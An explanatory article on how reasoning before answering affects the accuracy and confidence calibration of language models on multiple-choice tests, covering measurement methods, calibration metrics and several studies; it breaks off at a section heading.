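# Reasoning and overconfidence in language models that answer multiple-choice questions

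## Multiple-choice tests, written reasoning and calibration

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question immediately or write out some reasoning first. A model that reasons first is usually more confident in its choice, whether or not the choice is right. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on a large exam-style test and found that their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Reasoning often raises accuracy too. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models with special training in reasoning reported their confidence more accurately than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of reasoning and confidence.

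### From question to letter

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. A model writes one token at a time. Given all the text so far, $x$, it computes a score, the logit $L(y;x)$, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write this as

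$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

The software then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the end of $x$ and runs the model again on the longer text, so each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words.

In one question, Plaut and colleagues ask how nitrogen can return to the lithosphere directly from the atmosphere, and offer (A) lightning, (B) cellular respiration, (C) air pollution and (D) condensation. The prompt tells the model to reply with only the letter, so the letter is normally the first thing the model writes. To produce it, the model computes a probability for each of the four letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) had already used this method.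 Its prompts end with "Answer:", and whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability counts as the model's choice. An answer with no reasoning before it is a *direct answer*. The probability that the model assigns to the letter it selects is the *option probability*. Researchers also ask the model how sure it is (*stated confidence*), or repeat the question and count how often the most common answer appears (*agreement*).

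To get a *reasoned answer*, researchers ask the model to explain its reasoning before it answers. Fu and colleagues told their models to think step by step, "considering at least three steps", and to end with the letter of their answer. For direct answers, they asked for only the letter. Both prompts included the same sample question, about the average speed of a car, but only the step-by-step prompt showed the working. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is the *reasoning trace*, and researchers call producing one *chain-of-thought*.

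Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, write the probability of a direct answer as $P(a \mid x, \theta)$ and that of a reasoned answer as $P(a \mid x, r, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ the question, $r$ the reasoning trace and $a$ the answer. Under prompted reasoning, the parameters and the question stay the same, and the only addition is the trace, which the model wrote itself. It is therefore not obvious that the two probabilities measure the same thing, even though both are for the same answer letter.

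### Prompted reasoning and reasoning models

Fu and colleagues prompted their models to reason, whereas a *reasoning model* does so by default. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as the product of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Their traces are longer than those of ordinary models prompted to reason. According to Yoon and colleagues, a reasoning model tries alternative approaches, checks its answers and backtracks, and its trace often contains phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which ordinary models seldom write. Special markers usually separate the trace from the final reply.

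Some models, such as Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, can answer with or without thinking first. Yoon and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking by placing an empty thinking block at the start of its reply. Both modes use the same parameters, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean.

The labels can mislead, though. "Non-thinking" does not mean "direct". Yoon and colleagues gave all their models the same instruction to reason step by step, so the ordinary models in their study wrote reasoning traces too, only without the doubling back. They compared trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, whereas Fu and colleagues compared prompted reasoning with none. The same trap lies in public score tables. The evaluation company Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.9% with thinking on and 79.6% with thinking off, but its prompts ask every model for step-by-step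 reasoning, and the "nonthinking" version still used about 2,000 tokens per question, against some 10,500 for the other. Both scores belong to reasoned answers. (More thinking does not always win, either: a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the same list with thinking off, 81.6% against 76.5%.)

### The tests

Three tests recur in this literature. MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, which has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most of them with ten options. GPQA has 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts in the field reached 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access reached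 only 34% after more than half an hour on each question. Most evaluations now use GPQA's Diamond subset, 198 questions that the expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

How much reasoning helps depends on the test. Wang and colleagues report that it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19% but hurt performance on MMLU, where most questions test knowledge more than reasoning. Fu and colleagues, using different prompts and mostly different models, found that reasoning improved accuracy on MMLU too. The benefit is clearer on hard science questions. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had models answer GPQA questions directly, and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 65% right. Vals AI, which lets models reason, reports 93% for the same model on GPQA Diamond. The two sets of questions may differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

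Researchers who study confidence like multiple-choice questions mostly for practical reasons. Plaut and colleagues chose them because each question has exactly one correct answer, so there are no degrees of correctness or different valid wordings to deal with. Grading is exact and needs no human or machine judge. The answer is also a single letter, so it is one token with one probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model asked an open question about the first US president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and then neither probability shows how sure the model is that it was Washington.

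On a four-option question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model can also find the answer by eliminating options that look wrong. Eltahir and colleagues measured how much elimination helps. They pooled the options from several questions about one passage into a single list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This lowered accuracy on QuALITY, a reading test, by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. The probability a model gives an option also depends on the other options, so 0.9 on B may partly reflect how poor A, C and D are. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

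Wrong answer keys add some noise. Experts reviewing the material for MMLU-Pro found 350 of them among the questions carried over from MMLU. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is counted as confidently wrong.

The best models now make too few errors on GPQA Diamond to estimate how confident they are when wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which leaves about seven wrong answers out of 198, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. MMLU-Pro is much larger, so the top score in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* listing, 89.8%, still leaves more than a thousand errors.

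### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. For answer $i$, let $c_i$ be its confidence and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, 60% of the time when it is 0.6, and so on for every level $p$:

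$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

*Overconfidence* means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. *Discrimination* is a separate property, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. For a system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, the ranking of answers by confidence is what matters, so Welch and colleagues rely mainly on ranking measures.

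The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of zero is a perfect score. The formula ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a high ECE can come from too little confidence or too much. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy shows which. The choice of bins can also change the ECE somewhat for the same answers. Mei and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. When most confidences are close to 1, equal-width bins put nearly all the answers into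 the top bin, and equal-count bins split them up.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. In its two-outcome form it is the mean squared difference between the confidence in the chosen answer and what happened:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Because it works answer by answer, it reflects calibration and discrimination together.

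Discrimination alone has the AUROC, short for *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. Despite the name it has a plain meaning, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

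These measures can diverge from accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning, and has the same confidence in every answer within each round.

| | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Confidence in every answer | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (two-outcome) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
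| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each round has only one level of confidence, so only one bin is occupied and the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. That gap is $0.65 - 0.60 = 0.05$ in the direct round and $0.95 - 0.65 = 0.30$ in the reasoned one. For the Brier score, each right direct answer adds $0.35^2 = 0.1225$ and each wrong one adds $0.65^2 = 0.4225$, so 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones average 0.2425. After reasoning, a right answer adds only 0.0025 but a wrong one adds 0.9025, so the average rises to 0.3175 even though there are fewer wrong answers. Someone who takes the confidence figures at face value would expect 35 mistakes among the direct answers and find 40, but would expect only 5 among the reasoned answers and find 35.

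Confidence can discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. If the confidences in the reasoned round changed slightly, to 0.96 for the 65 right answers and 0.94 for the 35 wrong ones, the AUROC would jump to 1, because every right answer would outrank every wrong one. The ECE with ten equal-width bins would stay at 0.30, and the Brier score would barely change, to 0.31. Conversely, a model that gave all 100 reasoned answers a confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the mistakes.

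Papers compute Brier scores in different ways. Yoon and colleagues use the two-outcome form above, but others sum the squared errors over all the options, where the target probability is 1 for the correct letter and 0 for the rest. The summed form runs from 0 to 2. If the model in the example spreads its leftover probability evenly over the three letters it did not choose, its summed scores are 0.59 for the direct answers and 0.66 for the reasoned ones, compared with 0.24 and 0.32 in the two-outcome form. Fu and colleagues report Brier scores as high as 0.80 with ECEs no higher than 0.38, which fits the summed form and is very hard to get from the two-outcome form. Summed scores can be compared within a paper but not with two-outcome scores from other papers.

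The measures also diverge in real models, even when the models answer without reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on lettered questions, but these were mainly models that had not yet been tuned into chat assistants. Plaut and colleagues then tested 14 chat models on direct answers to five sets of questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero). The more accurate models did discriminate better. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, averaged an AUROC of 0.86. A chat model's overconfidence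 after reasoning is therefore not evidence that reasoning harms calibration unless it is compared with the same model's direct answers.

Reasoning can also worsen both calibration and discrimination. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic questions, the ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and the AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. In other domains, confidence after solving was often the better guide to correctness, and on trivia questions confidence shifted less. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) claims that better accuracy does not imply better calibration, and reports that allowing more reasoning can inflate confidence without a matching gain in correctness. Its evidence is narrow for a claim about language models in general, since it comes from small models and questions designed as reasoning traps.

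## How a model's confidence in an option is measured

Suppose a model picks option A, lightning, for the nitrogen question in the previous section. Researchers can measure its confidence in that option in four ways. The readings in this table are invented.

| Method | What researchers ask | What they read off | Reading | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | The question, with a request for a letter | The probability of the token "A" | 0.90 | One token | Token probabilities |
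| Stated confidence | The question, plus "how confident are you?" | The number in the reply | 95% | A few more tokens | Text only |
| Self-checking | "Is the proposed answer, lightning, true or false?" | The probability of "true" relative to "false" | 0.80 | A second query | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | The same question ten times | The share of replies that give the most common answer | 0.9 | Ten full answers | Text only |

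Nothing forces the four readings to match, and each can go wrong in its own way.

### Reading the probability of a letter

To read an option's probability, a program first has to find where the option letter belongs in the model's reply. When a model answers directly, researchers usually make the letter come first. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, start the model's reply with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Without that lead-in, a chat model may well open with "Sure" or "Certainly", and its first token then shows little about which option it favors.

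When a model reasons before answering, its answer letter comes at the end of a text that may be thousands of tokens long. A program can search the text for the letter, but the search fails when the model doesn't follow the requested format. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) instead let the model write its reasoning trace, then close the thinking block and read the probability of each letter at the answer position. They can also close the block early, for example after 512 tokens, to see which option the model would have picked at that point and with what probability.

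Software usually returns a log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, so −0.62 stands for $e^{-0.62}$, or about 0.54. Suppose A gets 0.54 and B, C and D get 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The letters add up to only 0.60, because the model has spread the other 0.40 over tokens such as "The". Researchers can report the 0.54 as it stands, or they can renormalise over the $K$ options, as Ding and colleagues do:

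$$q_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(j \mid x)}$$

Renormalising raises A's probability from 0.54 to 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. Which figure better describes the model's confidence depends on what the model would have written the other 40% of the time. If it would have written "The answer is A", only the format differs, and renormalising rightly ignores it. If it would have written "There is no correct option", renormalising hides real uncertainty. With four options, the top option's renormalised probability also can't fall below 0.25, even when the model has no basis for choosing among them.

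Researchers who have some questions with known answers can then correct the probabilities by *temperature scaling*. They divide every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities, and choose the $T$ that best fits the known answers. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities without changing their order. Ding and colleagues had to fit a separate temperature for each length of reasoning trace. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, it was 1.61 when the trace was empty and 4.07 when it was complete. These temperatures would reduce the 0.90 in the example to 0.73 before reasoning and 0.43 after it. The same raw option probability is therefore much less reliable after reasoning, so comparing raw values across the two conditions is risky.

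Reading the letter probabilities takes little time. On one graphics processor, the small model Qwen3.5-4B took about 101 milliseconds to process a prompt and 53 milliseconds to produce the probabilities. When it reasoned first, the median time was 30 seconds.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Language models favour some positions in a list of options over others, so part of the 0.90 for lightning may be due to its being listed first. Ding and colleagues measured this effect by rotating the options while keeping the letters in place. In our example, lightning would appear once under each of the four letters. They tested 8,359 items with two to sixteen options each. At least one rotation changed the most probable option on 37.5% of the items with Qwen3.5-27B and on 55.9% with the 4B model. Longer lists allow more rotations and therefore more chances for a change, so the rate on an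 exam with only four-option questions could be different.

The correction that Ding and colleagues use is to average over the rotations. If $P_r(k)$ is the probability of option $k$ under rotation $r$, the corrected probability is

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\sqrt[K]{P_1(k)\,P_2(k)\cdots P_K(k)}$$

where $Z$ makes the results add up to one. Taking this root of the product amounts to averaging the log-probabilities. To see why this works, suppose the log-probability is the sum of a part $s_k$ that depends on the option's content and a bonus $b$ that depends only on its letter, minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Over a full set of rotations every option collects every letter's bonus exactly once. The average bonus is therefore the same for all options, and it cancels when the probabilities are renormalised. The argument breaks down if the bonus depends on the option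 as well as the letter. A model might, for instance, treat "all of the above" differently when it comes last, and rotation would not fully remove that.

For Qwen3.5-27B, rotation raised accuracy on direct answers from 62.2% to 64.2% and lowered the ECE slightly, from 0.027 to 0.024. Most of the improvement in calibration came from temperature scaling, without which the rotated readings had an ECE of 0.115. A four-option question needs three extra passes, which are short because the text before the first option never changes. Reasoned answers are harder to rotate because a trace that ends in "so it must be C" no longer fits once the options have moved, and the model would have to write a new one for every rotation. Ding and colleagues rotate only the direct answers.

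### Asking the model how sure it is

Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The plainest prompt is from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023): "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." A note explains that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) request a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, with no other words. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) wait for the answer and then ask for a score from 0 to 100, "where 100 means full confidence and 0 means no confidence".

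Other prompts offer a verbal scale. Tian and colleagues let the model choose from a list of phrases that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", then converted the phrases to numbers in two ways. The first used the meanings that 123 people gave the phrases in a survey, and the second used the accuracy of the model's own answers at each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the second way cut the ECE from 0.148 to 0.028. This large gain comes from learning how the model uses the phrases, not from a change in what the model reports. Yoon and colleagues combine words and numbers in a ten-step scale, with "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)" at the top.

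A third way to prompt a model is to ask for several ranked guesses, each with its own probability. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one, its ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065. They took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But they had removed the answer options from the questions, so the model had to come up with its own alternatives, whereas a multiple-choice question already lists them.

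In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask models for a probability for every option and rescale the numbers if they don't add up to 1. Rescaling can matter a lot. A model that states 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ends up with 0.57 for its top option. The models were still overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across 11 models and six sets of questions, three of them with lettered options. They reasoned step by step on all the sets but one. Most models were underconfident on science and reading questions but overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy was only 58.6%.

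The timing of the question about confidence also matters. With a single guess on SciQ, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.234 when it gave its answer and probability together, and 0.340 when Tian and colleagues asked for the probability in a second message. Pawitan and Holmes asked for both confidence scores and betting odds. On questions about causes, GPT-4 Turbo gave itself a score of 95 or more for 78% of its answers, but when asked for fair odds on the same kind of question, it never offered better than even. Pawitan and Holmes note that the models interpreted the word "odds" differently. That may fully explain the gap, but someone who used only one of the two prompts would have reached a very different conclusion about the model's confidence than someone who used the other.

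### Round numbers and options that give hints

Models tend to state high, round numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that most values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suspect that the models imitate how people write about confidence. In an extreme case, Pawitan and Holmes got a score of 100 from both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on all 250 questions about logical fallacies, although the models answered only about two thirds of them correctly. A constant score like this has an AUROC of 0.5.

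The ECE can fail to reveal this problem. Using a step-by-step prompt on school mathematics, GPT-4 gave 100% confidence to all its answers and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, as Xiong and colleagues point out, but its confidence scores could not be used to identify any of the mistakes. Clustering also makes it hard to set a threshold. If nearly all the scores are 90, 95 or 100, someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human has only a few cutoffs to choose from.

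Newer models vary more in how they state confidence. Michael and colleagues had models estimate a person's age at death and state the probability that the estimate was close enough. On average, chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time and reasoning models 61%, but some individual models did not fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, classed as a reasoning model in the study, rounded 99% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, rounded 49% of the time. These rates may not carry over to multiple-choice questions, since the task was not multiple-choice. Yoon and colleagues found a similar contrast on trivia questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers into two confidence levels, around 85% and 95%, while a reasoning model built on the same base spread its answers more widely, though it rarely went below 55%. A later section discusses what these numbers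 reflect inside the model.

Multiple-choice questions add a complication because the options can reveal an error. If a model calculates that a circuit carries 42 amperes but the only options are 10, 25, 40 and 60, the calculation is probably wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, another hard multiple-choice test, tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they tended to pick the nearest option and state 85%. This difference was enough to raise the AUROC, and on a few sets of questions it gave an ordinary model a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart.

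Yoon and colleagues call the advantage unearned, which seems a little harsh, since noticing that an answer is missing from the list is a good reason for doubt. But the clue disappears when someone asks the same question without options, so an AUROC from a multiple-choice test may overstate how reliable a model's confidence will be if people mostly ask it open questions.

### Asking the model to check an answer

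Self-checking gives the answer back to the model for marking. Kadavath and colleagues described the method in 2022 and called the result P(True). Their prompt repeats the question, adds the proposed answer, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the letter. They then compare the probabilities of the two letters. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write the same quantity with the words themselves:

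$$p(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid x_{\text{ver}})}{P(\text{True} \mid x_{\text{ver}}) + P(\text{False} \mid x_{\text{ver}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{ver}}$ is the checking prompt. When the options True and False are labelled A and B, the check is also a multiple-choice question, and a bias towards A would raise P(True) for any answer.

Kadavath and colleagues tested self-checks on answers that models had written to open-ended questions. The checks were poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, with values near 0.5 for typical answers, but reasonably calibrated with twenty examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, particularly when the answers were short.

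On a four-option question, researchers can run the check on each option separately. Unlike option probabilities, the four results need not add up to 1, so a model may assign 0.8 to lightning and 0.6 to air pollution. This makes self-checking more informative in principle, since it can show that a model rates several options as likely, or none.

Models also report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) MMLU questions, each with a candidate answer. They placed the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. When the answer was in the model's turn, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average, stated percentages were 18 points higher, and ratings on a verbal scale were 27 points higher.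 They tested all four options this way, so the model was often rating an answer it had not chosen, and the placement alone was enough to raise its confidence.

Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence, and it requires no training. Xiong and colleagues tried a similar method three years earlier, asking for the model's confidence in a new chat session. Of the prompts they tested with GPT-4, this one gave the most consistent improvement. Kadavath and colleagues also found that their models rated their own answers too highly, but those models read plain text that didn't mark who wrote each part. Chat formats now mark the author of each message, so the bias can depend directly on those marks.

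A self-check normally requires the model to process the question and answer again, which takes a lot of compute when the answer includes a long reasoning trace. Ma and colleagues instead appended the checking question to the end of the original output. This reduced the tokens to process for the check by 88%, with about the same ECE.

### Repeating the question

With $M$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_M$, of which $\hat{a}$ is the most common, agreement is

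$$C_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when answer $a_i$ matches $\hat{a}$ and 0 otherwise. With ten repetitions, agreement can only take values in steps of 0.1. Agreement is a rough estimate of the option probability for direct answers sampled without any adjustment, but not for reasoned answers, because each repetition generates a new reasoning trace. High agreement can also mean that the model makes the same mistake every time.

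### Chat training and hidden probabilities

The models that Kadavath and colleagues found well calibrated in 2022 were base models, which have learned only to predict text. In a side experiment, they also tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. The calibration of these models looked very poor, although a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. OpenAI reported the following year that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration, and Tian and colleagues found the same when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B.

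*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. When a model assigned its answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

Meanwhile, many researchers had lost access to the models' probabilities. Xiong and colleagues gave this as one reason for developing methods that need only text, since the commercial models they wanted to study returned nothing else. Tian and colleagues had the same problem, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used agreement, the share of the most common answer, in place of the model's probability.

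That substitution affects how to read their best-known result, that stated confidence is often better calibrated than a model's own probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.078 when confidence was measured by agreement and 0.024 when the model stated it. For Claude 1 on SciQ, agreement was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.216 against 0.265 for stated confidence. None of the questions came with options, and most tested recall of facts, so the result is weak evidence about letter probabilities on a multiple-choice test. Xiong and colleagues reported worse results for stated confidence. With their plainest prompt, GPT-4 averaged an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of only 0.627 over eight sets of questions. In a separate comparison, methods that used token probabilities did somewhat better than text-only ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, though both scores are low.

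Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have since compared all these measures, apart from agreement, on the same MMLU questions. The table shows the average ECE over their six models for direct answers.

| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Self-checking, P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence, verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence, percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

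Post-training made every measure worse, and stated confidence is the worst of them here. This doesn't quite overturn the result of Tian and colleagues, because the scoring is different. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. Letter probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so they can't be high for all four. But a model asked about the options one at a time can state 90% for each, and an ECE of 0.61 suggests that something like this often happened. The table therefore shows that models are bad at rejecting wrong options presented one at a time. It is weaker evidence about a model's stated confidence in the option it chose, and its values can't be compared with an ECE for chosen answers only.

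The same experiment separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. Post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.19 for option probability when given the question as plain text, and the chat format added only about 0.03.

The kind of post-training also seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the model Mistral-7B, judging calibration by the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. The base version and one trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a *proper* loss, which a model minimises by giving each outcome its true probability. Preference training lacks this property, and a model can do well at it by putting nearly all its probability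 on the preferred reply.

If base models are better calibrated than post-trained models, they can be used as a reference for calibrating them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without labelled answers, and the base model can come from a different company. Using Google's small Gemma-3-12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2% to 7.0%.

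Yoon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the internals of commercial models are usually unavailable, and Ma and colleagues restricted their 2026 study to open-weight models for that reason. Much of the evidence on option probability therefore comes from open-weight models, often small ones, while the evidence on stated confidence includes the commercial models that most people use.

### Probabilities over a whole solution

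All the probabilities so far belong to one or two tokens at the end of the output. A reasoned answer contains hundreds or thousands of others, and each had a probability when the model wrote it. Ma and colleagues asked whether those are more useful. For an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, they compute the plain average and the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \qquad c_{\text{geo}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)^{1/n}$$

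where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. The geometric mean reacts more strongly to a few improbable tokens. They tested five open-weight models on three sets of mathematical word problems that ask for a number and offer no options, and compared each score with the same score computed over the final answer alone.

The plain average over the whole solution had a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, and the geometric mean did in 14. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school problems, the plain average reduced the ECE from 0.166 to 0.053. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that build up over a solution. Right and wrong solutions look alike at first because many begin with the same phrases, but the average probability then tends to rise in solutions that end correctly and fall in those that don't. The final number can be almost certain given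 the working before it, even when that working is wrong.

The gain looks less impressive on harder problems. On GSMHard, the same model was right only 35% of the time, and the plain average had an ECE of 0.457, so the average confidence it gave was probably around 0.8. That is about the same as on GSM8K, where accuracy was 82%. Some of the good calibration on GSM8K may therefore be luck, because token probabilities in fluent text average about 0.8 or 0.9, which happened to be close to the model's accuracy. The geometric mean had a lower ECE on GSMHard, 0.320, but that is still a large error.

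Confidence scores averaged over a solution's tokens may partly measure its length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mallappa scored each token by how strongly the model favoured its top candidates over the rest, which differs from the score Ma and colleagues use, and then took either the mean over the solution or the lowest average in any stretch of 2,048 tokens. Preferring the shorter solution matched the lowest-stretch score at picking out right answers on one set of problems and beat it on the other, with an AUROC of 0.715 against 0.585. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, neither confidence score did better than chance. Mallappa compares solutions to the same problem, while Ma and colleagues compare confidence with accuracy across problems,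 so both results can hold. It would still be worth checking how much the whole-solution average depends on length.

Another drawback of pooling for multiple-choice questions is that it gives one number for the whole solution and no probabilities for the options the model rejected.

A simpler remedy may be to keep the answer-token probabilities and correct them afterwards. Ma and colleagues fitted a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, a method called isotonic regression, and found that 50 problems with known answers were often enough. This cut the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard. Since the curve never reverses the order of two answers, it does little to improve discrimination. It also transfers badly; a curve fitted to a Qwen3 model on GSM8K raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems by 0.458.

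## Direct and reasoned answers compared on MMLU

Tairan Fu, Javier Conde, Gonzalo Martínez, María Grandury and Pedro Reviriego posted their comparison of direct and reasoned answers as a preprint in January 2025, and *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a revised version in 2026. The published title replaces "Even" with "Especially" in the preprint title's claim that reasoning makes language models more self-confident "Even When They Are Wrong".

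The revision's change from "even" to "especially" makes the claim stronger. "Even" requires only that confidence rises on wrong answers as well as right ones, while "especially" requires that it rises more on the wrong ones. This is harder to establish because the model's initial confidence also differs between right and wrong answers. The revision also adds ECE and Brier scores.

### Two answers to every question

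Fu and colleagues gave more than 15,000 MMLU questions, from every subject, to seven models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and five small open-weight models, including Meta's LLaMA3.1-8B. Every model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning, for a total of more than 100,000 pairs of answers. The reasoned answers end in a fixed form, such as {'sol': 'b'}, so the letter is easy to find.

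Because each model is compared with itself on the same questions, differences in knowledge, difficulty or post-training can't explain the results. However, the option a model chooses can change between the two rounds, which affects how the averages should be interpreted. If a model picks B directly and C after reasoning, the two probabilities are for different options, so the difference between them doesn't measure a rise in the model's confidence in either one.

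### Accuracy and confidence by subject

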